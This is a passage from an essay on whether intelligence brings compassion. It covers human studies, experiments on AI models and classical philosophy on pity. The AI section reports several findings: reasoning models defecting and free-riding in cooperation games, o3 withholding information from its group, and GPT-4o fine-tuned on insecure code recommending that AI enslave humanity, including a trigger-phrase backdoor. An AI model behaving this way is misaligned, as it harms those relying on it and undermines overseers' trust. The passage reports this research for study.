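| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 109,984 | 196 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | 329,621 | 375 | Stanek and Ones |
| Compassion (Big Five Aspect Scales) | 0.10 | 3,044 | 10 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Compassion (Big Five Inventory–2) | 0.01 | 1,477 | 4 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Altruism (NEO questionnaire) | −0.07 | 28,635 | 26 | Anglim and colleagues |
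| Tender-mindedness (NEO questionnaire) | −0.05 | 28,635 | 26 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Compassion | 0.21 | 357,568 | 17 | Stanek and Ones |

The last figure is much higher than the others, and it rises to 0.26 when Stanek and Ones correct it for the unreliability of the tests. Nearly all of its enormous sample comes from one survey, Project Talent, which tested American high-school pupils in 1960. When Stanek and Ones leave that survey out, in a companion set of tables called *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), only 16 samples totalling 3,021 people remain, and the correlation falls to −0.01. Project Talent has such a large effect because it supplies over 99% of the participants and Stanek and Ones weight each sample by its size. Anglim and colleagues included only four modern families of questionnaire, which excludes Project Talent, and their method also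 gives a single huge sample less influence.

The survey's size alone is no reason to dismiss it. High-school pupils vary more in ability than the university students who fill many psychology studies, and a wider range makes a real correlation easier to see. However, comparing the two sets of tables shows that Project Talent pupils with higher test scores described themselves as calmer, tidier, more sociable and harder-working, as well as more compassionate. Without Project Talent, the correlation drops from 0.27 to 0.10 for industriousness and from 0.13 to −0.02 for order. The cleverer pupils may really have been better in all these ways, but we would see the same pattern if they had a clearer idea of which answers looked good, or if weak readers had ticked boxes more or less at random.

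Smaller studies have found both positive and negative correlations. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online psychological tests, found correlations with IQ of about 0.12 for both agreeableness and empathy in its own sample and called them practically negligible. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* compared members of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, with three other groups and found no general difference in agreeableness, though Mensa members were slightly more critical of other people in two of the three comparisons. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and an agreeableness factor, but that factor also draws on symptoms such as hostility and paranoia, so it is not quite the same trait as agreeableness.

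All of this evidence depends on people describing themselves. A clever person may be better at guessing the admirable answer, or may hold themselves to a stricter standard and report less kindness than they show. Among the NEO scales, modesty had one of the more negative correlations with intelligence, at −0.08, so clever people don't seem to undersell themselves in general. Incentives can also distort the answers. Anglim and colleagues report a correlation of just 0.02 between intelligence and honesty–humility, a trait that includes sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. About two thirds of the people behind that figure were applying for jobs when they answered, so they had a reason to make themselves look good.

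Women on average describe themselves as more agreeable than men do in these questionnaires, and men in these samples scored slightly higher on the intelligence tests. Controlling for sex raised the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness by only 0.022.

The highest correlation Anglim and colleagues report between intelligence and compassion is 0.10, which makes Aaronson's angle about 84 degrees. If the two traits are jointly normal, about 53 of every 100 people above the median in intelligence would also be above the median in compassion, compared with 50 if the traits were uncorrelated.

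### Callousness and crime

Manipulating people may seem to require intelligence, and fiction often portrays manipulators as highly intelligent. Psychologists study three unpleasant traits under the name "dark triad": narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Narcissists feel superior and want admiration. Machiavellians manipulate people coldly and have no firm moral standards. Psychopaths lack remorse and empathy, and often act impulsively and break the law.

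In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, Michels (2022) pooled 143 studies and found no meaningful relation between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. According to Clearer Thinking, his correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and those in an earlier meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. Michels had far more results for psychopathy (192) than for narcissism or Machiavellianism (15 each). In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, more intelligent people tended to score lower on narcissism (−0.20) and sadism (−0.24), but intelligence had almost no correlation with Machiavellianism (−0.02).

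Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole. The relation was positive for the interpersonal part of psychopathy, which covers superficial charm and lying, but negative for the affective part, which covers callousness and lack of remorse. So more intelligent people may be very slightly less callous and slightly more likely to charm and deceive. Michels also found a small negative correlation with the impulsive, lawbreaking side of psychopathy. Researchers have often studied psychopathy in prisons, though, and those samples exclude psychopaths who are clever enough to stay out of prison.

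The link between intelligence and crime is stronger. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues report that intelligence has a correlation of −0.13 with both antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder, the diagnoses for adults and young people who persistently violate others' rights. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men, from army assessments at about age 18, to the national register of convictions. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime (standardised coefficient −0.19).

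Adjusting for the family's social and economic position during childhood changed the figure only to −0.18, so poverty seems to explain little of the link. The researchers then compared full brothers, who share parents and usually a home and neighbourhood, and found a coefficient of −0.10. Things that brothers share therefore seem to explain a good part of the link, but not all of it.

In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested whether clever criminals simply get caught less by asking teenagers in New Zealand about their own offences. Those who admitted to delinquency had lower IQs than those who didn't, whether or not the police knew about them. This is good evidence that getting caught less doesn't explain the link between IQ and teenage delinquency, but weaker evidence about embezzlement or tax fraud, which few teenagers are in a position to commit. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), James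 Oleson reports that several hundred adults with very high IQs admitted to more offending than a comparison group did. His volunteers may have been unusual, but convictions for violence still cover only one way of harming people.

Even if the effect on crime is real, it may not come from greater benevolence. Two men in a pub may be equally angry and want equally badly to hit someone, but one goes home because he thinks of his job and the police. People who do well at school usually have more to lose from a conviction and easier ways to make money. Lochner and Moretti (2004) found that arrests and imprisonment fell when US states forced pupils to stay at school longer. That supports Aaronson's belief that education improves behaviour, but it doesn't show that education did so by making people care more about others, since education also raised their wages.

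### Games with and without a future

Experiments with money avoid some of the problems of self-report. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), the economist Garett Jones collected experiments from 1959 to 2003 in which students at American universities played this game repeatedly. Students cooperated about 5 to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT admissions test. Because the comparison is between universities, it could reflect wealth, campus culture or anything else that differs between selective universities and others. It also can't show which students within a university cooperated more.

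Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos designed a better test in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They tested participants' abstract reasoning, then put the higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. In each session, people played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the game with the same partner would continue, so games lasted four rounds on average. The two groups began by cooperating about equally often. With experience, the higher scorers came to cooperate nearly all the time, while cooperation among the lower scorers declined.

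When the researchers lowered the probability of another round to 0.5, so that games lasted two rounds on average, the difference between the groups disappeared. This is hard to explain if the more intelligent players cared more about their partners, because defecting hurts a partner just as much in a short game. It makes sense if they were better at seeing that a small gain now would lose them future cooperation, and at sticking to a plan based on this. The researchers also grouped people by agreeableness. More agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but that effect faded.

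An experiment by Burks, Carpenter, Goette and Rustichini (2009) with about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States suggests the same thing. The trainees played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. Those with better cognitive skills predicted others' moves more accurately. When they moved second, they also distinguished more sharply between generous and stingy partners, so they were more reciprocal but no kinder to the stingy ones.

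The trainees with better cognitive skills were also more patient about money. Shamosh and Gray (2008) found the same link in a meta-analysis of 24 studies, with a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Patience helps in any repeated game, because the reward for cooperating today is a partner who cooperates tomorrow. A market trader who gives honest weight only to keep his customers would do very well in Proto and colleagues' long games. So when clever people cooperate more, we often can't tell whether they are kinder or only more patient.

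### Giving when nothing comes back

The dictator game has only one round. The experimenter gives one person some money, and that person decides how much, if any, to pass on to a stranger, who can't do anything in return. This comes closer to measuring benevolence, although the giver may still want to look generous to the experimenter.

The results are inconsistent, sometimes within one study. *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (Chen, Chiu, Smith and Yamada, 2013) found that students with higher SAT scores in mathematics gave more in a dictator game, but students with higher university grades gave less. On a second measure, a series of smaller choices about dividing money, students with higher scores and students with higher grades were both more generous. Grades depend on effort and ambition as well as ability, which might explain part of the disagreement. Family income could matter too, since students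 from richer families tend to have higher SAT scores and can more easily give away a few dollars.

Millet and Dewitte (2007) found that people who contributed unconditionally to a common pool did better on an intelligence test, and interpreted such giving as a way to advertise ability. If they are right, even a gift to a stranger may be partly self-interested. These experiments are small compared with the questionnaire studies. They are consistent with cleverer people being slightly more generous, but they don't establish an effect large enough to rely on when the recipient has nothing to offer.

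### Ethics professors

Knowledge of right and wrong might be a better thing to measure than intelligence in general. If it improves people, the effect should be clearest in those who study ethics for a living.

For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They asked about topics including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and giving to charity. They checked some answers against behaviour, for example by looking at voting records and sending emails that seemed to come from students. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue.

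The ethicists did have stricter opinions on some issues. About 60% of them rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and fewer than one in five professors outside philosophy. Yet more than a third of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the groups did not clearly differ in this. Schwitzgebel (2009) had earlier found that specialised ethics books were more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

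Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, the ethicists behaved no better on most issues, but they had stricter views on vegetarianism and also reported eating less meat.

So professional knowledge of ethics seems to do little for how people act. But ethicists chose their subject, and the surveys don't show how they would have acted without it. Perhaps some people take up ethics because they find it hard to be good, and studying it brings them up to the average. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) avoided this problem with an experiment. They assigned 1,332 students either to a class on the ethics of eating meat or to one on charitable giving, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% among the others.

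The students' behaviour really changed after one article and a 50-minute discussion (some also watched a video). This shows that moral argument can change how people act, at least for a while. Most of the students presumably disliked animal suffering already, so the class could build on that concern.

### From people to other minds

Nearly everyone in these studies became attached to a caregiver as a child, and nearly everyone feels at least some distress when they see another person in pain. If more intelligent people behave better, it may be because intelligence helps them act on these shared feelings, for example by noticing sooner that a friend is in trouble or working out which charity would do more good. Even a clear correlation between intelligence and compassion in humans would therefore give little reason to expect compassion from a mind without those feelings.

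The weak correlation still counts against the popular belief that intelligence makes people kind. If intelligence had a strong tendency of its own to produce benevolence, one would expect to see it in humans, who usually start with some concern for others that reasoning could extend, and who depend on one another all their lives, so that being kind often benefits them. But the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness is about zero, which also counts against the opposite belief, that clever people are colder.

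Someone could reply that intelligence increases kindness only far beyond the human range, so the differences between people are too small to reveal the effect. Aaronson imagines Yudkowsky objecting in a similar way that the gap between the mathematician Évariste Galois and an average school bully is microscopic compared with the gap between a superintelligence and Galois. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from human IQ scores to a superintelligence, whether people with higher scores turn out to be more kind or less.

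## Whether more capable AI models behave better

Nobody can raise a person's intelligence without changing anything else about them, but AI developers can come closer to this with models. They release the same kind of language model in several sizes, and they can copy a finished model, train the copy on something new and compare the two. Researchers can use experiments on models to answer some questions that they can't answer by studying people, though only about the kinds of model that companies have built.

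A model's moral knowledge, statements and actions can differ. A model that sells plane tickets might have learned that people consider hidden fees dishonest, write a good paragraph explaining why, and still add a hidden fee when instructed to raise revenue. A language model's statements and actions aren't sharply distinct, because it acts mainly by producing text. A game move that makes another player lose points is closer to an action than a stated opinion is, although nobody is really worse off.

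### Agreement with human moral judgements

Several studies use the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each participant chose which of two groups a car should hit in an unavoidable accident. Researchers used 40 million of these decisions to estimate how much weight people give to nine features, such as the victims' age and whether they were crossing legally. Being human rather than a pet raised the chance of being saved by about 60 percentage points on average, which gives this feature a weight of 0.6.

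A language model can answer the same dilemmas, and its nine weights can then be compared with the human ones. If *m*ₖ is the model's weight for feature *k* and *h*ₖ is the human weight, the distance between them is

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto measured this distance for 52 models. Among those whose size was public, larger models tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between distance and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of the smaller models were above 1. But newer versions were not reliably closer. For example, the distance for Google's smallest Gemma model grew from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates.

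*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended this to 75 model configurations, with between 270 million and a trillion parameters, and found a stronger correlation of −0.73. The distance was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large therefore has about 79% of the distance, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

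Being close to the average human answer is not the same as being good. People in the Moral Machine experiment tended to save fit people before overweight people, and high-status people before low-status people. Some versions of Anthropic's Claude had the opposite preferences, which moved them further from the human answers, yet many people would say that status should not matter. Language models also learn by predicting what people write, so we would expect a better model to predict human moral opinions better, however it behaves. These results are therefore good evidence that larger models know more about human morality, but weak evidence about how they act.

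### The training behind the good behaviour

Any comparison between strong and weak AI models has trouble separating the effects of capability from those of training in good behaviour, because developers work on both. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also hire testers to provoke bad behaviour so that they can train the model out of it. The companies with the most money for building large models also have the most money for this work.

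Takemoto partly accounted for this by comparing models within the same family and by checking whether release date explained the trend, which it didn't. But he mostly tested models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, and he had no measure of how much work they had put into each model's behaviour. Myers and Everett attribute the link between capability and moral agreement largely to this deliberate work. They add that a capable model does not show the same agreement if it never had such training or if someone has removed the training's effects.

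In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, was better aligned than its predecessors on nearly every measure it had. But it also judged that the model probably posed a greater alignment risk than any of those predecessors, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

### Models in cooperation games

Games played for points give some evidence of how models behave. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) asked whether reasoning makes models more selfish. Earlier experiments had found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game cooperated more often. Some psychologists took this to mean that people are generous on impulse but become selfish when they reflect, though others dispute this.

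In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of four players can put their points into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. Someone who puts in 100 points gets back only 50, while each of the others gains 50. If all four contribute, everyone doubles their points, but each player does better by keeping their own.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered at once, but in 33% when Li and Shirado had it work through 15 steps first. It wrote these steps itself, and in one trial the last step included ensuring its own self-interest, so the procedure may have added selfishness as well as reasoning.

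Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with "reasoning" versions or models from the same developers, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Each played 100 single-round games of each kind:

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Share given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 | 50% / 42% |
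| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 | 41% / 32% |

The reasoning model was less cooperative in every pair, which counts against the idea that more thinking brings more kindness. But the size of the drop varied widely. Claude still cooperated in 96 games out of 100 when it reasoned, while DeepSeek V3 cooperated in only 3 without reasoning. Whatever made these two models so different affected their cooperation far more than reasoning did.

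Selfish choices sometimes led to lower earnings. When groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned. Proto and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people. However, Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had less reason than those people to expect another round.

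Later work doesn't support a general rule that more capable models are more selfish. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner and fairly similar in how many steps ahead they reasoned. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the differences in cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

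Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative either. Google's Flash models went from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. OpenAI's rate appears to fall from 50.3% to 1.5% over several generations, but that comparison ends with much smaller models, and the full-sized GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso's comparisons across sizes also need some care, because the smaller models played against one another as well as against fixed strategies, while the nine leading models faced only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its partner had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on who it plays. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it almost never cooperated even after its partner had.

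The last round of a game of known length is especially informative, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a final goal for the Claude models, but admits that they may not have applied the usual reasoning about last rounds. The models' training could produce either the goal or the failure to apply that reasoning.

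De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested whether models understand such games. In their "harmony game", cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does, so a purely selfish player who understood the game would always cooperate. Older models without extended reasoning sometimes didn't cooperate, whereas newer reasoning models did almost every time. An older model's choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore reflect confusion or habit as much as generosity or greed. In the last round, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others regularly defected. De Melo and colleagues note that the two sets of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

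Capable models don't always help, even when helping has no downside. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same model in a group and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. Each copy had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept it too. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

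Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling. When a program answered every request on the models' behalf, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the rest of the job. When the program made all the requests and o3 had only to answer them and submit its finished tasks, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 withheld information. That fits its behavior in the ordinary version, where it truthfully answered only 60% of requests. That explanation is less convincing for o3-mini, which also did badly when the requests were automatic but had answered 95% of them in the ordinary version. Perhaps it could not handle so many automatic requests.

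Across the eight models in this experiment, the correlation between general capability and group performance was only 0.16. Eight models are far too few to establish whether the two are related, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78. A small bonus for sharing made the withholding models share much more.

A model's behaviour in a game can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models playing a public goods game often stopped cooperating sooner when the instructions were in Vietnamese than when they were in English. Changing the language doesn't make a model more or less benevolent, so a single cooperation rate is a poor measure of the model's values.

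### Similar ability, different conduct

Researchers can also get around the problem of training by starting with one capable model and changing only what it learns about how to behave. Betley and colleagues did something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example was a request for help with computer code, followed by an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. None of the examples was about ethics.

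The researchers then asked the new model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others offered malicious advice. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour on many unrelated ones.

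A copy trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did a copy trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone did not cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant quietly harming someone who trusted it.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions that included the phrase, and otherwise behaved normally. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so its underlying abilities presumably were too. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that one level of ability can go with two different sets of values.

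The effect of fine-tuning on a model's general abilities is less clear. Betley and colleagues counted only answers that a second model judged to be coherent. But fine-tuning on flawed code damaged some models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report that a coding model from Alibaba gave coherent answers only 67% of the time after such training. By training on other examples, such as bad medical advice, they produced models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. Coherence is a low standard compared with a full set of ability tests, but these models' misalignment was clearly not caused by a loss of intelligence.

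Bostrom claimed only that such combinations are possible in principle, and these experiments give a modest example in practice. A few thousand examples can make a capable model behave much worse while leaving it able to write fluent, relevant answers. If ability itself kept a model good, this should have been much harder. But the experiments didn't produce anything like a paperclip maker. Most of the altered GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, and the bad ones were mainly things it said in conversation, not plans it carried out.

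The bad behaviour also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. So the narrow training seems to build partly on existing tendencies. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well and did less damage elsewhere.

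This suggests that a model's values are connected to one another, even if they are largely independent of its ability. A model that learns to deceive programmers also starts to recommend tyranny, perhaps because it has learned from human writing to associate such behaviours. The same connection may make good behaviour easier to restore. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring a misaligned model largely back to normal.

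### What people infer from a clever machine

A model's ability is a poor guide to its conduct once its training changes, so it matters how readily people infer one from the other. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies, using several designs. In four pilot studies, participants read experts' forecasts about AI or descriptions of a particular system. One system was described as either good or bad at vaccine research, but helping to make vaccines is itself kind, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

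In two of the five main studies, each participant read about one agent, either a man called Tom or OmegaAI, and rated it once. In two others, participants rated the same agent before and after a breakthrough. In the last, they said directly how much a boost in intelligence would change each trait. People who rate an agent twice may guess what the researchers hope to find, so it helps that those who rated it only once gave similar answers about morality.

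Participants expected greater intelligence to improve an agent's understanding of morality more than its motivation to act morally. But in the final study they expected a large gain in motivation too, with a standardised effect of 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for Tom. Those who expected a larger gain in motivation also tended to expect a larger gain in trustworthiness.

When participants rated each agent before and after its intelligence rose, trust in the AI, OmegaAI, increased by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in the man, Tom, hardly changed (0.12). The effect on perceived danger was much less consistent. Greater intelligence had no clear effect on how dangerous the AI seemed in two of the main studies, made it seem very slightly safer in another (−0.17) and made it seem more dangerous in the last (0.46). Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a more intelligent AI to be better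 able to do harm but less inclined to, and that these expectations partly cancel out.

The participants were mostly British and rated imaginary agents in short stories, so their answers may not predict how far they would trust a real system with their savings. Some may also have assumed that the developers of a powerful AI would make it ethical, although the stories about breakthroughs mentioned only intelligence. The result may not hold for every kind of intelligent agent, since Koverola and colleagues (2022) found that people judged humans to be less moral if they had gained superhuman abilities through brain technology.

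For now, the expectation that a more capable AI model will behave better may often be right, because leading developers work on both capability and behaviour. Myers and Everett warn that this belief could undermine itself, because if the public and policymakers think that good behaviour comes automatically with intelligence, they have less reason to insist that developers keep working on it.

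## The claim that compassion belongs to the weak

The opposite of the belief that Myers and Everett studied is that the strong and clever outgrow compassion. The studies of human intelligence already count against the part about cleverness. Strength is a separate matter, and since Plato's time writers have connected compassion with weakness in at least four ways:

- The origin claim is that weak people invented the morality that praises compassion, to protect themselves from the strong.
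- The symptom claim is that feeling compassion shows a person to be weak.
- The handicap claim is that compassion makes a person or group lose to others who have less of it.
- The value claim is that compassion is not worth having.

These claims need different evidence. Historians could investigate the origin claim. Psychologists can test the symptom claim by measuring whether secure or powerful people feel less compassion than others. Testing the handicap claim requires comparing how compassionate and callous agents fare. None of this would settle the value claim, which depends on what matters besides winning. If a woman swims out to save a drowning stranger and both die, her compassion was a handicap, but hardly anyone would call it worthless.

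### Callicles and the tame lions

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, gives one of the earliest statements of the origin claim. He says that the weak, who are the majority, make the laws for their own benefit. They fear anyone able to take more than an equal share, so they teach that taking more is shameful and unjust. Callicles thinks that by nature it is just for the stronger to have more, and he cites animals and conquerors such as Xerxes, the Persian king who invaded Greece. He says that cities take their strongest citizens young and tame them like lions, by teaching them equality, but that a man with enough force would break free and become the master of those who had tamed him.

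Callicles attacks equality and says very little about compassion. His strong man has people he cares about. Callicles complains that a victim of injustice can't protect himself or those dear to him, and he thinks a ruler would be wretched if he could give his friends no more than his enemies. Someone could accept his whole speech and still admire compassion towards friends. But Callicles rejects the idea that the strong owe anything to anyone else.

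Socrates first gets him to agree that "stronger" and "better" mean the same thing, and then argues as follows:

1. The many are stronger than any one man, since they impose their laws on him.
2. So the laws of the many are the laws of the better, and are right by nature.
3. The many hold that justice is an equal share, and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
4. So equality is just by nature and not only by custom.

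In Plato's dialogue, Callicles grudgingly accepts the premise about popular opinion but protests that by "stronger" he never meant a rabble of slaves with strong bodies. He now says he means "wiser". Socrates asks whether the best weaver should therefore have the biggest cloak, and Callicles settles on defining the stronger as people with the intelligence and courage to run a city.

After this change, Callicles' evidence no longer supports his claim. Xerxes and the lions were supposed to show that the strong get more in nature, but wise and brave people often get less. Socrates makes the important point that people who are weak individually can be strong together, but his argument doesn't show that equality is just. If a tyrant with a loyal army overpowered the many, the same reasoning would make the tyrant's orders just. The argument also depends on nobody being stronger than everyone else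 combined, which was true in Athens but need not be true of every possible agent.

### Help without pity

The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote *Of Clemency* in about AD 55 for the young emperor Nero, his former pupil. Seneca was a Stoic, and the Stoics taught that a wise person stays calm whatever happens. He calls pity "a disease of the mind" and the failing of a weak nature that gives way at the sight of other people's troubles. People who feel pity, he argues, look at someone's plight and ignore its cause. With some contempt for women, he describes old women who would break open the prison because the worst criminals were in tears.

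Seneca makes the symptom claim only about pity. His wise man gives a hand to the shipwrecked, shelter to the exile and money to the poor, without the disdain that makes charity insulting. He spares a son because the mother weeps. He does everything a pitying person would do, but calmly, because grief clouds the mind and helping requires clear thought. Levine, who has translated the passage, suggests that "compassion" may be a better English word than "clemency" for the *clementia* that Seneca recommends. Levine keeps "pity" for *misericordia*, which Seneca rejects.

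If that is right, one of the most famous ancient critics of pity was defending something close to compassion. His wise man resembles the steady-handed nurse on the burns ward. But Goetz and colleagues define compassion as a feeling, and although a perfect Stoic would be benevolent, it is unclear how much feeling he would have left.

Baruch Spinoza put a similar view in the form of a proof. In the *Ethics* (1677), part four, proposition 50, he argues that pity is bad and useless in a person who lives by reason:

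1. Pity is a kind of sadness, and sadness is bad in itself because it reduces our power to act.
2. The good that comes of pity is that we try to free the other person from their misery.
3. Someone who lives by reason already wants to do that.
4. So pity gives such a person nothing except the sadness.

Spinoza adds that false tears easily deceive us, and that people who act from pity often regret it later. But he restricts his conclusion against pity to people who live by reason. He says we rightly call someone inhuman if neither reason nor pity moves them to help others, so for people who don't live by reason, pity is much better than nothing.

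The proof depends on its third step, which Spinoza defends elsewhere in the *Ethics*. He argues that nothing is more useful to people than other reasonable people, so a reasonable person wants for others the good they want for themselves. This is plausible for people, who need one another. But an agent that did not need others could plan very well and have neither pity nor Spinoza's reason to help.

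### What Nietzsche claimed

In the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche lists Plato, Spinoza, La Rochefoucauld and Kant as earlier thinkers who were very different but all had a low opinion of pity. He went further than any of them and made all four claims at one time or another, but with exceptions that popular accounts tend to leave out.

In the first essay of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche says that "good" was first a word that nobles used for themselves, meaning powerful and high-born, while "bad" meant little more than common. As part of his evidence, he notes that the German *schlecht* (bad) was once the same word as *schlicht* (plain). In his account, the powerless hated the nobles but couldn't take revenge in action, so their resentment created new values instead. They called the noble "evil" and then called themselves "good" because they were unlike him.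 They also came to call their inability to hit back forgiveness and their timidity humility. Nietzsche calls this reversal a revaluation of values.

Nietzsche illustrates it with lambs who resent birds of prey. The lambs decide that the birds are evil and that whoever is least like them must be good. The birds reply that they have nothing against lambs and even love them, since nothing tastes better. Nietzsche thinks blaming strong people for acting strong is as silly as blaming the birds for hunting. In his view, such blame wrongly assumes that a strong person has a neutral self that could choose to be weak.

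Nietzsche's history doesn't quite fit the slogan that the weak invented compassion. He says that priests began the revaluation, and he describes them as a rival branch of the aristocracy. The essay is also more about humility, patience and forgiveness than about compassion.

Nietzsche attacks pity most directly in *The Antichrist*, which he wrote in 1888. In section 7 he makes the handicap claim in two forms, arguing that pity drains the person who feels it and makes suffering contagious, and that it works against natural selection by preserving what is ready to die. He makes the value claim in section 2, where he defines the good as whatever increases power and the bad as whatever comes from weakness, and calls active pity for the weak more harmful than any vice. He also writes that the weak should perish and that people should help them to do so. It is hard to see how a careful reading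 could make this harmless, though some admirers try to soften it.

Yet in section 293 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche imagines a man who is a master by nature, able to carry out a decision and protect what is his. The weak, the suffering and even animals gladly come to him. Nietzsche says that such a man's pity has value. He despises the pity of people who are suffering themselves, and of those who preach pity. In section 260 he allows that a noble person also helps the unfortunate, though more from an excess of power than from pity.

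These passages undermine the symptom claim as a general rule. If pity can come from weakness in one person and from strength in another, we can't infer from someone's pity that they are weak. We would need other evidence of whether they were strong, and their pity would add nothing to it. Nietzsche also approves of some pity in these passages, which makes his value claim less sweeping than *The Antichrist* suggests.

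Nietzsche also argues against compassion on the sufferer's behalf. In *The Gay Science* (1882), section 338, he says that people who rush to help usually don't know what a misfortune means to the person going through it, who may need the hardship to become who they are. A widower whose friends hurry him out of his grief might well agree. But the argument is much less convincing when applied to toothache or famine, and a compassionate friend can understand that someone would rather struggle alone.

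### From where a value came from to what it is worth

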